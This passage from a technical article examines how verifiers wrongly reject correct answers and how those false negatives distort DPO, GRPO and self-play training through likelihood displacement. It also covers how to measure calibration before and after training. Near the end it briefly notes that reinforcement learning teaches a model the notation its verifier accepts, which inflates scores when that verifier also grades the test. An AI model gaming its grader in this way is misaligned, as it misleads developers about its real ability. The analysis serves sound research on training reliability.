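To convert the share of rejected answers that are correct into a false-negative rate, a developer also needs to know how many answers the verifier accepted. Suppose it accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and 38.5% of the 400 it rejects are also correct. The verifier has then rejected 154 of 754 correct answers, a false-negative rate of about 20%. With the same 38.5%, the rate would be 61% if the verifier had accepted only 200 answers and 4% if it had accepted 900.

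The abstract of the TinyV paper blurs this distinction by giving 38% as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave about a million responses in total. If Prime Verifier accepted all those not counted as rejected, it rejected about 10% of correct answers. Some of those responses lacked the requested format, so the real rate was probably a little higher. Huang and colleagues found a similar rate for rule-based verifiers, which rejected 14% of correct maths answers on average.

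The conversion also works in the other direction. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the false-negative rate is $f$, and the verifier accepts no wrong answers, the correct share of the rejected is

$$s = \frac{f a}{f a + (1 - a)}$$

With $f$ fixed at 14%, $s$ is about 6% for a model that gets 30% of questions right, 17% at 60% accuracy and 56% at 90%. It rises because a more accurate model produces more correct answers for the verifier to wrongly reject, and fewer wrong ones. Self-play fine-tuning rejects every answer the model generates, so $f = 1$.

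### Which notations verifiers fail

A developer can test a verifier without judges by rewriting the reference answers. A fraction typed with a different LaTeX command, or followed by a full stop, is still the same fraction, so every rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, another paper from September 2026, Xin applied 43 such rewrites and other test changes to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifier configurations. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. The two lowest rates, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from the same software library, Math-Verify, with different settings.

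The rejection rates differ greatly by notation:

| Rewrite | Math-Verify, plain expressions | Math-Verify, LaTeX | String normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces, line breaks, full stops | 50.0% | 37.2% | 4.4% |
| Sets | 97.5%* | 37.5% | 100%* |
| Square roots | 31.4%* | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Unreduced fractions, such as 2/4 | 100%* | 0.0% | 100%* |

An asterisk marks notation that the configuration is not documented to handle. Xin excludes these cases from the overall acceptance rates. This is fair to the software but overstates its quality as a source of training data, because a model loses its reward when its correct answer is rejected, whether or not the notation is supported. The string normaliser has the highest overall acceptance rate, 95.2%, although it rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction.

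The fourth configuration compares answers as text, then as numbers, then as algebra. It crashed on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted all the others. A training pipeline that scores a crash as 0 would turn every crash into a false negative, and the developer would find the cause in the error logs, not in the comparison rules.

Xin attributes 93.0% of the failures of the LaTeX configuration to spaces and punctuation. That figure depends on the mix of rewrites, about half of which were of this kind. The configuration rejected rewrites involving sets at just as high a rate. The effect on training depends on how often a model writes each form, which may be why the differences between verifiers are much smaller on real outputs. In the study of groups of eight, Xin scored about 200,000 answers by a small Qwen model with a different set of four rule-based verifiers. Exact string matching accepted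 24.7% of the answers and the most flexible verifier accepted 26.3%, so exact matching lost only about 6% of what the flexible one accepted. Testing with rewrites is an easy way to find a verifier's weak spots before an audit, but it cannot replace a sample of the model's own answers.

### Wrong answers that turned out to be right

A data set meant to contain only wrong answers can still include many correct ones. Earlier researchers tested whether RLVR can cope with bad references by using answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong as the reference answers. Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of these answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that eight were correct.

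Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers it could find to each question, a symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong answer with this list, and GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers in a different format. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, added the errors they found to its instructions, and repeated the process on a new sample. They found no errors in the final 100 decisions, but the error rate could still be up to 3% at 95% confidence. They removed 16.4% of the data in total. The stored reference was incomplete for 9.0% of the data, typically because it gave only one of several valid answers.

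The 16.4% estimate does not fit well with finding eight correct answers in a sample of 20. If the true share were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about once in a hundred tries. The full check may have missed correct answers, and Zhu and Kang give the share as at least 16%. But GPT-5 Pro may also have listed some wrong answers as valid, which would make the estimate too high. This did no harm for Zhu and Kang's purpose, because they wanted a set without correct answers and losing a few wrong ones didn't matter.

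Correct answers hidden among the wrong references had changed the result of the earlier research, which concluded that training on entirely wrong references works nearly as well as training on correct ones. After the clean-up, a model trained on the wrong references scored 9 points lower on the maths benchmark MATH-500 than one trained on correct references.

### How an audit goes wrong

A judge that compares each answer with the reference will repeat the reference's mistakes. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark answers and told it, "You do not need to answer the question itself." Its marks agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93), but the people also judged each answer against the reference, so all three could agree on the wrong mark if the reference was wrong. The problem can be large outside maths. Zhu and Kang had to correct 372 of the 600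 examples (62%) they checked from a data set that pairs questions with database queries.

Hiding the reference from the judge creates a different problem, because the judge then has to solve the question itself. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as judges without references and found that they missed more correct answers as the questions got harder. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, reports that the judges rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% in the easiest. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard questions, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution. An audit without references can therefore undercount false negatives on hard questions. Using one judge with the reference and one without makes it less likely that both will miss the same correct answer.

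Two judges may still make the same mistakes for other reasons. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Using judges from different developers is a sensible precaution, but even their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Many judges also accept too many wrong answers. In one test on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and failed 16.2% of the correct ones. If 15% of the rejected answers were correct, this judge would mark 41% of them as correct. Some judges instead fail too many correct answers. A reward model in the same survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but failed 39.2% of correct ones. Without the person's sample, a developer cannot know whether a judge accepts too many answers or too few.

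On open-ended questions, the person may not be able to decide either. Judges can differ widely even with a rubric, a written list of criteria. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, the accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. The correction by Lee, Zeng and colleagues assumes that people agree or have a rule for resolving disagreements. Without such a rule, a single percentage is misleading. If two reviewers both accept 30 of 200 rejected answers and disagree about another 14, the estimate ranges from 15% to 22%, before allowing for sampling error. For preference pairs, the reviewers should also judge separately whether the rejected response is correct and whether it is at least as good as the chosen one.

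Finally, an audit goes out of date as the model improves. The model gives more correct answers, and the verifier may also reject a larger share of them, as Huang and colleagues found when they tested rule-based verifiers on stronger models. Xu and colleagues report that the share of training questions with at least one false negative rose to 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for another. That share is a running total and cannot fall, so its increase is weaker evidence of a rising rate than it seems.

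Judges can also become less accurate as the model they grade improves. Without reference answers, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by the relatively weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring the verifier's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and publishing the verifier's version and settings with the result.

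## Working out what a false negative does to the model's probabilities

A developer can use an audit to count the correct answers marked as rejected in the data, but not to learn how training on that data changes the model. A short calculation is enough to work out part of that change. If each answer had its own independent score, false negatives would make the model's answers less varied but usually no less accurate. In real models, answers share parameters, so training against one correct answer can move probability to a wrong one.

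### The DPO gradient

The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its slope with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-probabilities, plus a constant that comes from the frozen reference model. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

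The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, the pair's weight, sets how hard training pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. It depends only on the margin $m$, so a correct rejected answer gets the same weight as an incorrect one with the same margin.

Rafailov and colleagues describe this factor as measuring how wrongly the model orders the pair, and they found that models can degenerate without it. But "wrongly" here means contrary to the label. If a correct answer is labeled as rejected and other training data keep making it more likely, the margin becomes negative and the weight grows. At a margin of −2, the weight is about seven times what it is at +2. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model orders contrary to their labels, including pairs where the label is wrong.

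### Ties in a fixed order and in random order

Suppose every comparison in the data ranks "Red" above "Green" as a color of the rainbow. The loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, keeps falling towards 0 as the margin $m$ grows, so it has no minimum at any finite margin. The gradient also shrinks slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, its weight drops to a tenth of its starting value only after the ratio of the probability of "Red" to that of "Green" has grown by a factor of about six trillion, and in practice training ends long before that.

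If labellers order the tie at random, the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\bigr]$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. The two pushes cancel there, and if the margin drifts away, the average push brings it back. The model keeps whatever ratio of "Red" to "Green" it had before training.

A slight preference among labellers for one colour can upset this balance and make the model nearly certain of that answer. If labellers pick "Red" 60% of the time, the minimum moves to $m=\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.405$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of the two probabilities then grows by a factor of $1.5^{10}\approx 58$. This effect, often called preference collapse, is one candidate explanation for overconfidence.

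Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a rule that covers all these cases, assuming for simplicity that training on one answer does not affect the others. An answer becomes more likely in a training step if it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model currently predicts, and less likely if it wins a smaller share. In a randomly ordered tie, both shares are one half and nothing changes. If the data always rank the stored reference answer above a correct alternative, the reference always wins more often than predicted, and the alternative's probability keeps falling because it never wins. Developers create this second situation whenever they pair reference answers with samples from a model, even if they did not mean to rank the two.

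Random ordering also protects less than its average effect would imply. The pushes cancel only if the same tie appears in both orders, and many preference sets contain each prompt once. Each of those ties gets a single random order, and its push is offset only if the model generalises from similar questions with the opposite order. A soft label of one half would set the target at $m=0$ for each pair separately.

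### An example with three answers

We now assume each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Raising an answer's logit raises its log-probability and lowers the other answers', but most of these terms cancel in the DPO gradient. A gradient step therefore raises the chosen answer's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged.

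Let "Red" and "Green" start at 0.40 each and the wrong answer "Brown" at 0.20. After enough steps to raise the first logit by one and lower the second by one, the unnormalised values are $0.40e \approx 1.087$, $0.40/e \approx 0.147$ and 0.20. Dividing by their sum, 1.434, gives the new probabilities:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" (correct, chosen) | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| "Green" (correct, rejected) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
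| "Brown" (wrong, in no pair) | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The model has lost most of its variety, but its chance of answering correctly has risen from 0.80 to 0.86, even though the only training pair was a false negative. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues saw maths scores rise even when every rejected answer was correct. A calibration test that uses only the top answer's probability would also show an improvement, because "Red" is correct and its probability has moved closer to 1. Training is far from finished, because with $\beta=0.1$ the margin is only 0.2 and the weight has dropped only from $0.50\beta$ to $0.45\beta$.

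The wrong answer can gain probability if the rejected answer starts out more likely than the chosen one. With "Red" at 0.10, "Green" at 0.70 and "Brown" at 0.20, the same shift gives 0.37, 0.35 and 0.27. Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.73 because "Green" loses more probability than "Red" gains. If training continues, "Brown" returns to 0.20 once "Red" and "Green" have swapped probabilities, and then falls further. But a short training run could end before then, and this starting point is common because a model usually assigns a higher probability to its own wording than to a human writer's.

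In both examples, "Red" becomes more likely. When each answer has its own logit, training on a single pair always makes the chosen answer more likely, but in real models the chosen answer often becomes less likely. Lasting harm to accuracy requires a mechanism that these examples leave out.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies that mechanism and calls it likelihood displacement. The loss goes down as intended, but so does the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The probability they lose moves to other responses, which is benign if those are as good as the chosen ones and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

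The cause is how a language model computes its logits. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a list of numbers, its unembedding. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results (the inner product). When the two responses are single tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This changes the logit of every token whose unembedding has a nonzero inner product with that difference.

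If the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, their difference leaves out what they share, which may be the meaning. In an invented example, each unembedding has two numbers, one for denial and one for how typical the word is as a short reply. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 2). Training on a pair with "No" chosen and "Never" rejected moves the hidden embedding along (0, 1), which has no denial component. After a move of three units, the logit of "No" has risen by 3 and that of "Yes" by 6.

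| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| "Yes" (in no pair) | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The probability ratio of "No" to "Never" has grown twentyfold, so the loss has fallen, but the model's answer is now usually yes. Real training also changes the unembeddings, and Razin and colleagues' theory covers both kinds of change. According to one of their theorems, the chosen token loses more probability when its unembedding is more similar to the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens are more similar to the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one.

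The researchers kept the rest of the experiment as simple as possible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model answered with one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. The table gives the average starting probability of the preferred token and the lowest level it reached.

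| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "no", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
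| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "maybe", "no", "never" |

The largest fall in probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability went to variants such as "yes" in lowercase or with a space in front. Anyone measuring confidence by the probability of one exact string would have seen it collapse, even though the model's answer stayed the same. The harmful cases were the pairs with similar meanings. "Sure" and "Yes" are about equally good answers, but training the model to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" made "No" more likely.

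Training on a single prompt until the loss is low is an extreme case, and displacement does not appear immediately in every setting. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on one pair, the chosen response and a response similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. When they took one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to pairs with related content, whose updates affect one another.

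### A score for similar pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues predict displacement with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). It uses the model's hidden embeddings at every position in a response. If $H_w$ is their sum over the chosen response and $H_l$ their sum over the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the inner product of $H_w$ with itself. A higher score means a more similar pair. With $H_w=(3,1)$, a rejected response with $H_l=(3,2)$ scores $11-10=1$, while one with $H_l=(0,3)$ scores $3-10=-7$. Scoring a data set takes one pass of the model over it, without any training.

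To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in a preference data set, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. On the UltraFeedback data, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception for every model. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses gained probability. The edit distance between the two responses in a pair, which earlier researchers had proposed as a warning sign, was not a useful predictor.

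CHES measures the risk of displacement, not whether the rejected answer is correct. Two solutions that differ only in the last digit would probably score high, even though the rejected one is wrong and therefore a true negative. The score also tends to be higher for pairs with a long rejected response, because nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer response adds more of them. Razin and colleagues therefore use a length-adjusted version when they filter data.

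### When both answers refuse

The strongest evidence that ties themselves do harm comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and preferred a refusal to a non-refusal. If both responses were the same type, a reward model broke the tie. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Because the training was meant to teach refusal, the rejected response in each of those pairs was a false negative.

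After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Training had the opposite of its intended effect, although the data contained no pair in which a harmful response was preferred to a refusal.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals. The refusal rate fell as it had on the full data, so the false negatives were enough to produce the drop. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect. The results were also similar when the researchers broke ties at random instead of with the reward model. The cancellation that holds on average did not prevent the drop in these models, probably because each request came with one pair in one fixed order.

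These results concern small models and a behaviour that is easy to classify, so they don't establish that rejecting correct factual answers makes a model state falsehoods at a similar rate. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO usually improves general instruction-following, so displacement may be mostly benign in that setting.

### Holding up the chosen answer

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the logarithm in the loss. If the chosen answer starts with a probability of 0.40, raising it can add at most $\log 2.5\approx 0.92$ to the log-ratio, because the probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the rejected answer's probability towards 0 can add an unlimited amount. DPO can therefore reach an arbitrarily low loss by suppressing the rejected answer, even if the chosen one also becomes less likely.

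A common remedy adds a second loss term, weighted by $\alpha$, that directly raises the chosen answer's probability. The total push on the chosen answer's log-probability then has size $\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\alpha$. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the added term is at least ten times as strong as DPO's own, and it stays constant as the margin grows. Cho and colleagues plotted the loss for several values of $\alpha$ and found that 0.01 and 0.1 changed little, while 10 moved the model far from its starting point.

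Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the model's probability for the rejected answer in the denominator of the log-ratio with a mixture: $\lambda$ times that probability plus $1-\lambda$ times the reference model's. The mixture cannot reach 0, so lowering the rejected answer's probability further eventually does little to reduce the loss. For a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the chosen answer's probability never drops below $1-\lambda$ times its starting value. With $\lambda=0.5$, "Red" would stay above 0.20.

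But the guarantee applies only to "Red". For a single pair, Bounded-DPO's loss is lowest when the chosen answer has probability 1 and the rejected answer has probability 0. Both remedies can keep probability from shifting to wrong answers, but they still train the model away from "Green".

### Displacement in GRPO

In GRPO, the size of the push on an answer depends on how the rest of its group scored. If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of the answers to a question, each rejected answer gets an advantage of $-p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When it accepts seven of eight answers, the rejected one gets −2.65, while each accepted answer gets only +0.38. The penalty is largest on easy questions, where a rejection is also most likely to be the verifier's mistake. The damage is more limited than in DPO because GRPO trains on fresh samples. Once an answer has become rare, the model seldom produces it, so training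 seldom pushes it down again.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for displacement in this setting. They sampled eight answers per maths question and kept the questions with both accepted and rejected answers. They then applied a single GRPO update for each question, resetting the model each time. On many questions the accepted answers gained very little probability, and on some they lost it. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties on rejected answers, the accepted answers often gained several times as much probability.

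The rejected answers to the questions with the smallest gains included one with the right result in the wrong format, a kind of false negative common in verifier audits, and another that was nearly correct. Both shared most of their reasoning with the accepted answers, so penalizing them also penalized the accepted answers.

Dropping all penalties is not the solution. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model trained without them averaged 39.8% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. The researchers instead reduce the penalty on selected tokens, in three steps:

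1. For each token in a rejected answer, compute how much a penalty on it would lower the probability of the accepted answers. The estimate uses the same kind of inner product between hidden embeddings as CHES.
2. Set a threshold based on how strongly the accepted answers influence one another.
3. Multiply the penalty on every token above the threshold by a factor smaller than one.

One example question is how many primes below 30 are odd. A rejected answer takes the right approach but leaves out 29 and gets 8 instead of 9. The method picks out words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the correct part of the reasoning.

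This raised the average score in all five comparisons, by between 0.8 and 2.4 points, but the evidence for better accuracy is weaker than these gains suggest. The largest gain, from 33.9% to 36.3% on a 3-billion-parameter model, comes almost entirely from six more correct answers on two small competition sets, while the scores on two of the three larger sets fell. The effect on probabilities is clearer. In the single-update test, the accepted answers gained more probability than under ordinary GRPO on every question. For false negatives, the method should work best when the overlooked answer resembles the accepted ones, so a correct answer reached by a different route would keep more of its penalty.

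### Correct steps in failed searches

The same problem can grow until training breaks down. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models that answer questions with the help of a search engine. The first step is usually a search query, and a good query can still lead to a wrong answer. By training step 140, about 60% of the failed attempts began with a query that found the same documents as a successful attempt. GRPO gives the whole attempt one advantage, so it penalised these queries along with the wrong answers, which makes the queries false negatives at the level of a single step.

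In the run the researchers describe in most detail, the probability of correct responses first stagnated, then declined from about step 60 while the reward was still rising. It dropped sharply after step 120, and training collapsed soon afterwards. A developer who watched only the reward would have had little warning of the collapse.

The model's outputs also became more random before the collapse, as its probability spread over more tokens. In the three-answer example, probability instead became concentrated on one answer. Penalising correct answers can therefore make a model's probabilities either too concentrated or too spread out, and theory alone is not enough to predict which will happen in a given training run.

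To prevent the collapse, the researchers added a penalty that applies when an update makes a step in an accepted response less likely. Training remained stable with a penalty weight of 0.2, but a weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. On a 7-billion-parameter base model, the average score on seven question sets rose from 0.350, the best result before the collapse, to 0.480. The penalty protects responses that did at least as well as their group's average. A correct response that the verifier rejects does worse than average, so it gets no direct protection.

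### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) rejects correct answers more systematically than any other method in common use, because it always labels the reference answer as preferred and the model's answer from the previous round as rejected. If the model is right 70% of the time, about 70% of the rejected answers are correct.

Yet SPIN improved the first model it was tested on. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* reports that the model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. After the first round, its scores had risen by more than 10% on school maths and more than 5% on a test of common falsehoods. SPIN is meant for human-written reference answers, but the ones in this test came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. One example in the paper shows that the method can also help honesty.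 Asked how people in Southampton commute, the model made up exact percentages, while the reference answer began with a statement that current data were not available. The generated answer was a proper negative here, and after one round the model's answer no longer contained invented figures.

The paper also responds to the worry about false negatives with a proof. If the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers, the loss is already at its minimum, so training gives the model no net push. As with the randomly ordered tie, any two texts are then equally likely to appear in either order, and the pushes cancel on average.

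The proof is sound, but what it guarantees depends on the data. At the start of a round every margin is 0 and all pairs have equal weight. In the model with separate logits, the average push on an answer is then proportional to its share in the data minus its probability under the model. For the three answers from before:

| Answer | Model's probability | Push if the data contain only "Red" | Push if the data contain "Red" and "Green" equally |
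|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| "Green" | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| "Brown" | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

If the data contain both colours, SPIN raises both and lowers only the wrong answer. But a typical fine-tuning set has one answer per question. The upward and downward pushes then balance only when the model always gives that answer. Until then, SPIN pushes "Green" down twice as hard as "Brown", because the model says it twice as often. The model can still learn to vary its answers if the set has many similar questions with different answers. A fact that appears only once has no such questions to offset the push toward a single answer.

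Later work found that SPIN's gains do not last. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran SPIN for five rounds on Mistral-7B, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, from an overlapping team, did the same on Zephyr-7B. Each paper also proposes a successor to SPIN. The table shows average scores over ten benchmarks, with a different set for each model.

| Model and method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
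|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

With SPIN, both models peaked in the third round. The later declines are under one point on average, but on school maths Mistral-7B fell from 40.3% to 34.7%. Both papers attribute this to the shrinking difference between reference and generated answers, since the loss becomes constant when the two are identical. That can explain why the models stop improving, but a constant loss has zero gradient and wouldn't change the model. For the score to fall, some pairs must still be making the model worse.

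Likelihood displacement is a plausible effect of false negatives. Wang and colleagues found that the reference answers became less likely over SPIN's first round, and the margin grew only because the generated answers fell faster. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that in nearly half of the second-round pairs, the reference answer had the higher reward, meaning it had gained more relative to the previous model, but was still less likely than the generated one. Neither observation proves that correct rejected answers caused the decline, because wrong answers similar to the reference could have the same effect.

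The two successors stabilise training in different ways. SPACE uses one loss term to raise the reference answer's probability and another to lower the generated answer's. If the two texts are identical, the terms oppose each other and hold the probability at its current level, much as a randomly ordered tie does. T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, drops the comparison with the previous model's probabilities and adds an answer from the original model to each pair. Training then ranks the reference answer first, the latest generated answer second and the original model's answer last.

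Neither method checks whether a generated answer is correct. On average, SPACE still pushes an answer up when its share in the data is larger than its probability under the previous model, and down when it is smaller, so with one stored answer per question the probability of "Green" still falls. T-SPIN ranks the original model's answers last even when they were right.

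## Measuring calibration before and after training, and finding the cause of a change

Training on false negatives can leave a model's probabilities too concentrated or too spread out, so a developer has to measure the effect of a particular run. The developer can test the model on the same questions before and after training to see whether its calibration changed. The cause of a change is harder to find, because preference training can also make a model overconfident for several other reasons.

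### Running the test

1. Save the model at each stage: before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after any reinforcement learning. Give every version the same questions, none of them from the training data, in the same prompt format.
2. Sample many answers to each question and group them by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence, and that group's answer is the one to grade.
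3. In a separate run, ask the model to state its confidence, and analyse these figures on their own.
4. Grade all versions with the same grader, and have a person recheck a sample from each stage.
5. For each stage, report accuracy, mean confidence and ECE together, with an interval for the change.

Step 2 follows Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 responses per question and, for most tasks, had a strong language model reduce each response to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. If 35 of the 50 responses reduce to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 0.70. If the model shifts from answering "Yes" to answering "yes", the probability of the exact string "Yes" collapses, but this measure does not change.

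Measures based on a single response take less compute but are easier to misread. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean is 0.71, so the same answer can look doubtful or fairly safe depending on the measure. The geometric mean also rises when the model adds predictable tokens. If one token has probability 0.5 and the other 14 are near-certain, the mean is about 0.95. For open-ended questions, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) instead asks the model whether its answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

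These measures can give different results for the same training run. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares twelve of them on six models and three data sets, and reports that the best-calibrated measure can change with the number of passes over the training data. For models that reason before answering, the result also depends on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), the confidence of a model trained with reinforcement learning predicted success weakly before it began to reason and strongly once it had finished. A developer should therefore choose the measure before training and keep to it.

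Mean confidence minus accuracy shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which the ECE does not. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a classifier trained on clean labels had an ECE of 7.0% and was overconfident by 6.6 points. With 10% of the labels wrong, the ECE was almost the same, at 6.4%, but the classifier was underconfident by 4.6 points.

The ECE also tends to be higher on smaller tests, because it adds up absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance differences don't cancel across bins. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.10 on 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, and roughly 0.01 on 10,000. Every stage therefore needs the same number of test questions, and small changes on small test sets are weak evidence that calibration has changed.

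### How grading errors distort the result

If a model is right with probability $a$, and the grader fails a share $f$ of correct answers and accepts a share $g$ of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is

$$a_{\text{measured}} = a(1-f) + (1-a)\,g$$

A model that is 80% confident in each answer and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. If the grader marks a tenth of the correct answers wrong and makes no other errors, the measured accuracy is 72%, and the model looks 8 points overconfident.

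Real graders can do worse. One language model grader in the survey by Gupta and Joshi failed 16.2% of correct maths answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With that grader, this model's measured accuracy would be about 74%. The two kinds of error partly cancel here, but not in every bin. Where the model is 95% confident and 95% accurate, it would look 14 points overconfident, because the grader has few wrong answers to accept. Where it is 30% confident and 30% accurate, it would look 19 points underconfident. The reward model in the same survey that failed 39.2% of correct answers would make the 80% model look about 31 points overconfident.

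Grading errors distort a comparison between stages less when the error rate is constant, but training often changes the rate. Suppose a model is 80% confident and 80% accurate at both stages, but training teaches it to answer in full sentences. If the grader missed 2% of the correct answers before training and misses 10% after, the model will appear to have become 6.4 points more overconfident, even though only its style has changed.

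The opposite can happen when the training verifier also grades the test. Reinforcement learning teaches the model the notation that the verifier accepts, so measured accuracy rises even if the model has learned no mathematics, and calibration appears to improve. An independent grader avoids this. Answers checked by hand should come from each confidence bin at each stage, because the grader's overall error rate is not enough to correct a calibration plot.

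### What the published comparisons found

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had become poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well with a reward model built from people's preferences. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI with first observing the problem and looks for it in open models. Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested one model trained with RLHF and three trained with DPO on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, many of them on medicine and other academic subjects. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, divided by the total probability it gave to the four answer letters.

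| Model | Preference training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | RLHF | 43.4% | 14.22% |
| Olmo 2 7B | DPO | 62.1% | 15.55% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | DPO | 62.3% | 19.53% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 63.3% | 20.10% |

These figures describe the models after preference training, so they don't measure how much that training added. The sample also isn't representative. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated models and passed over Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent.

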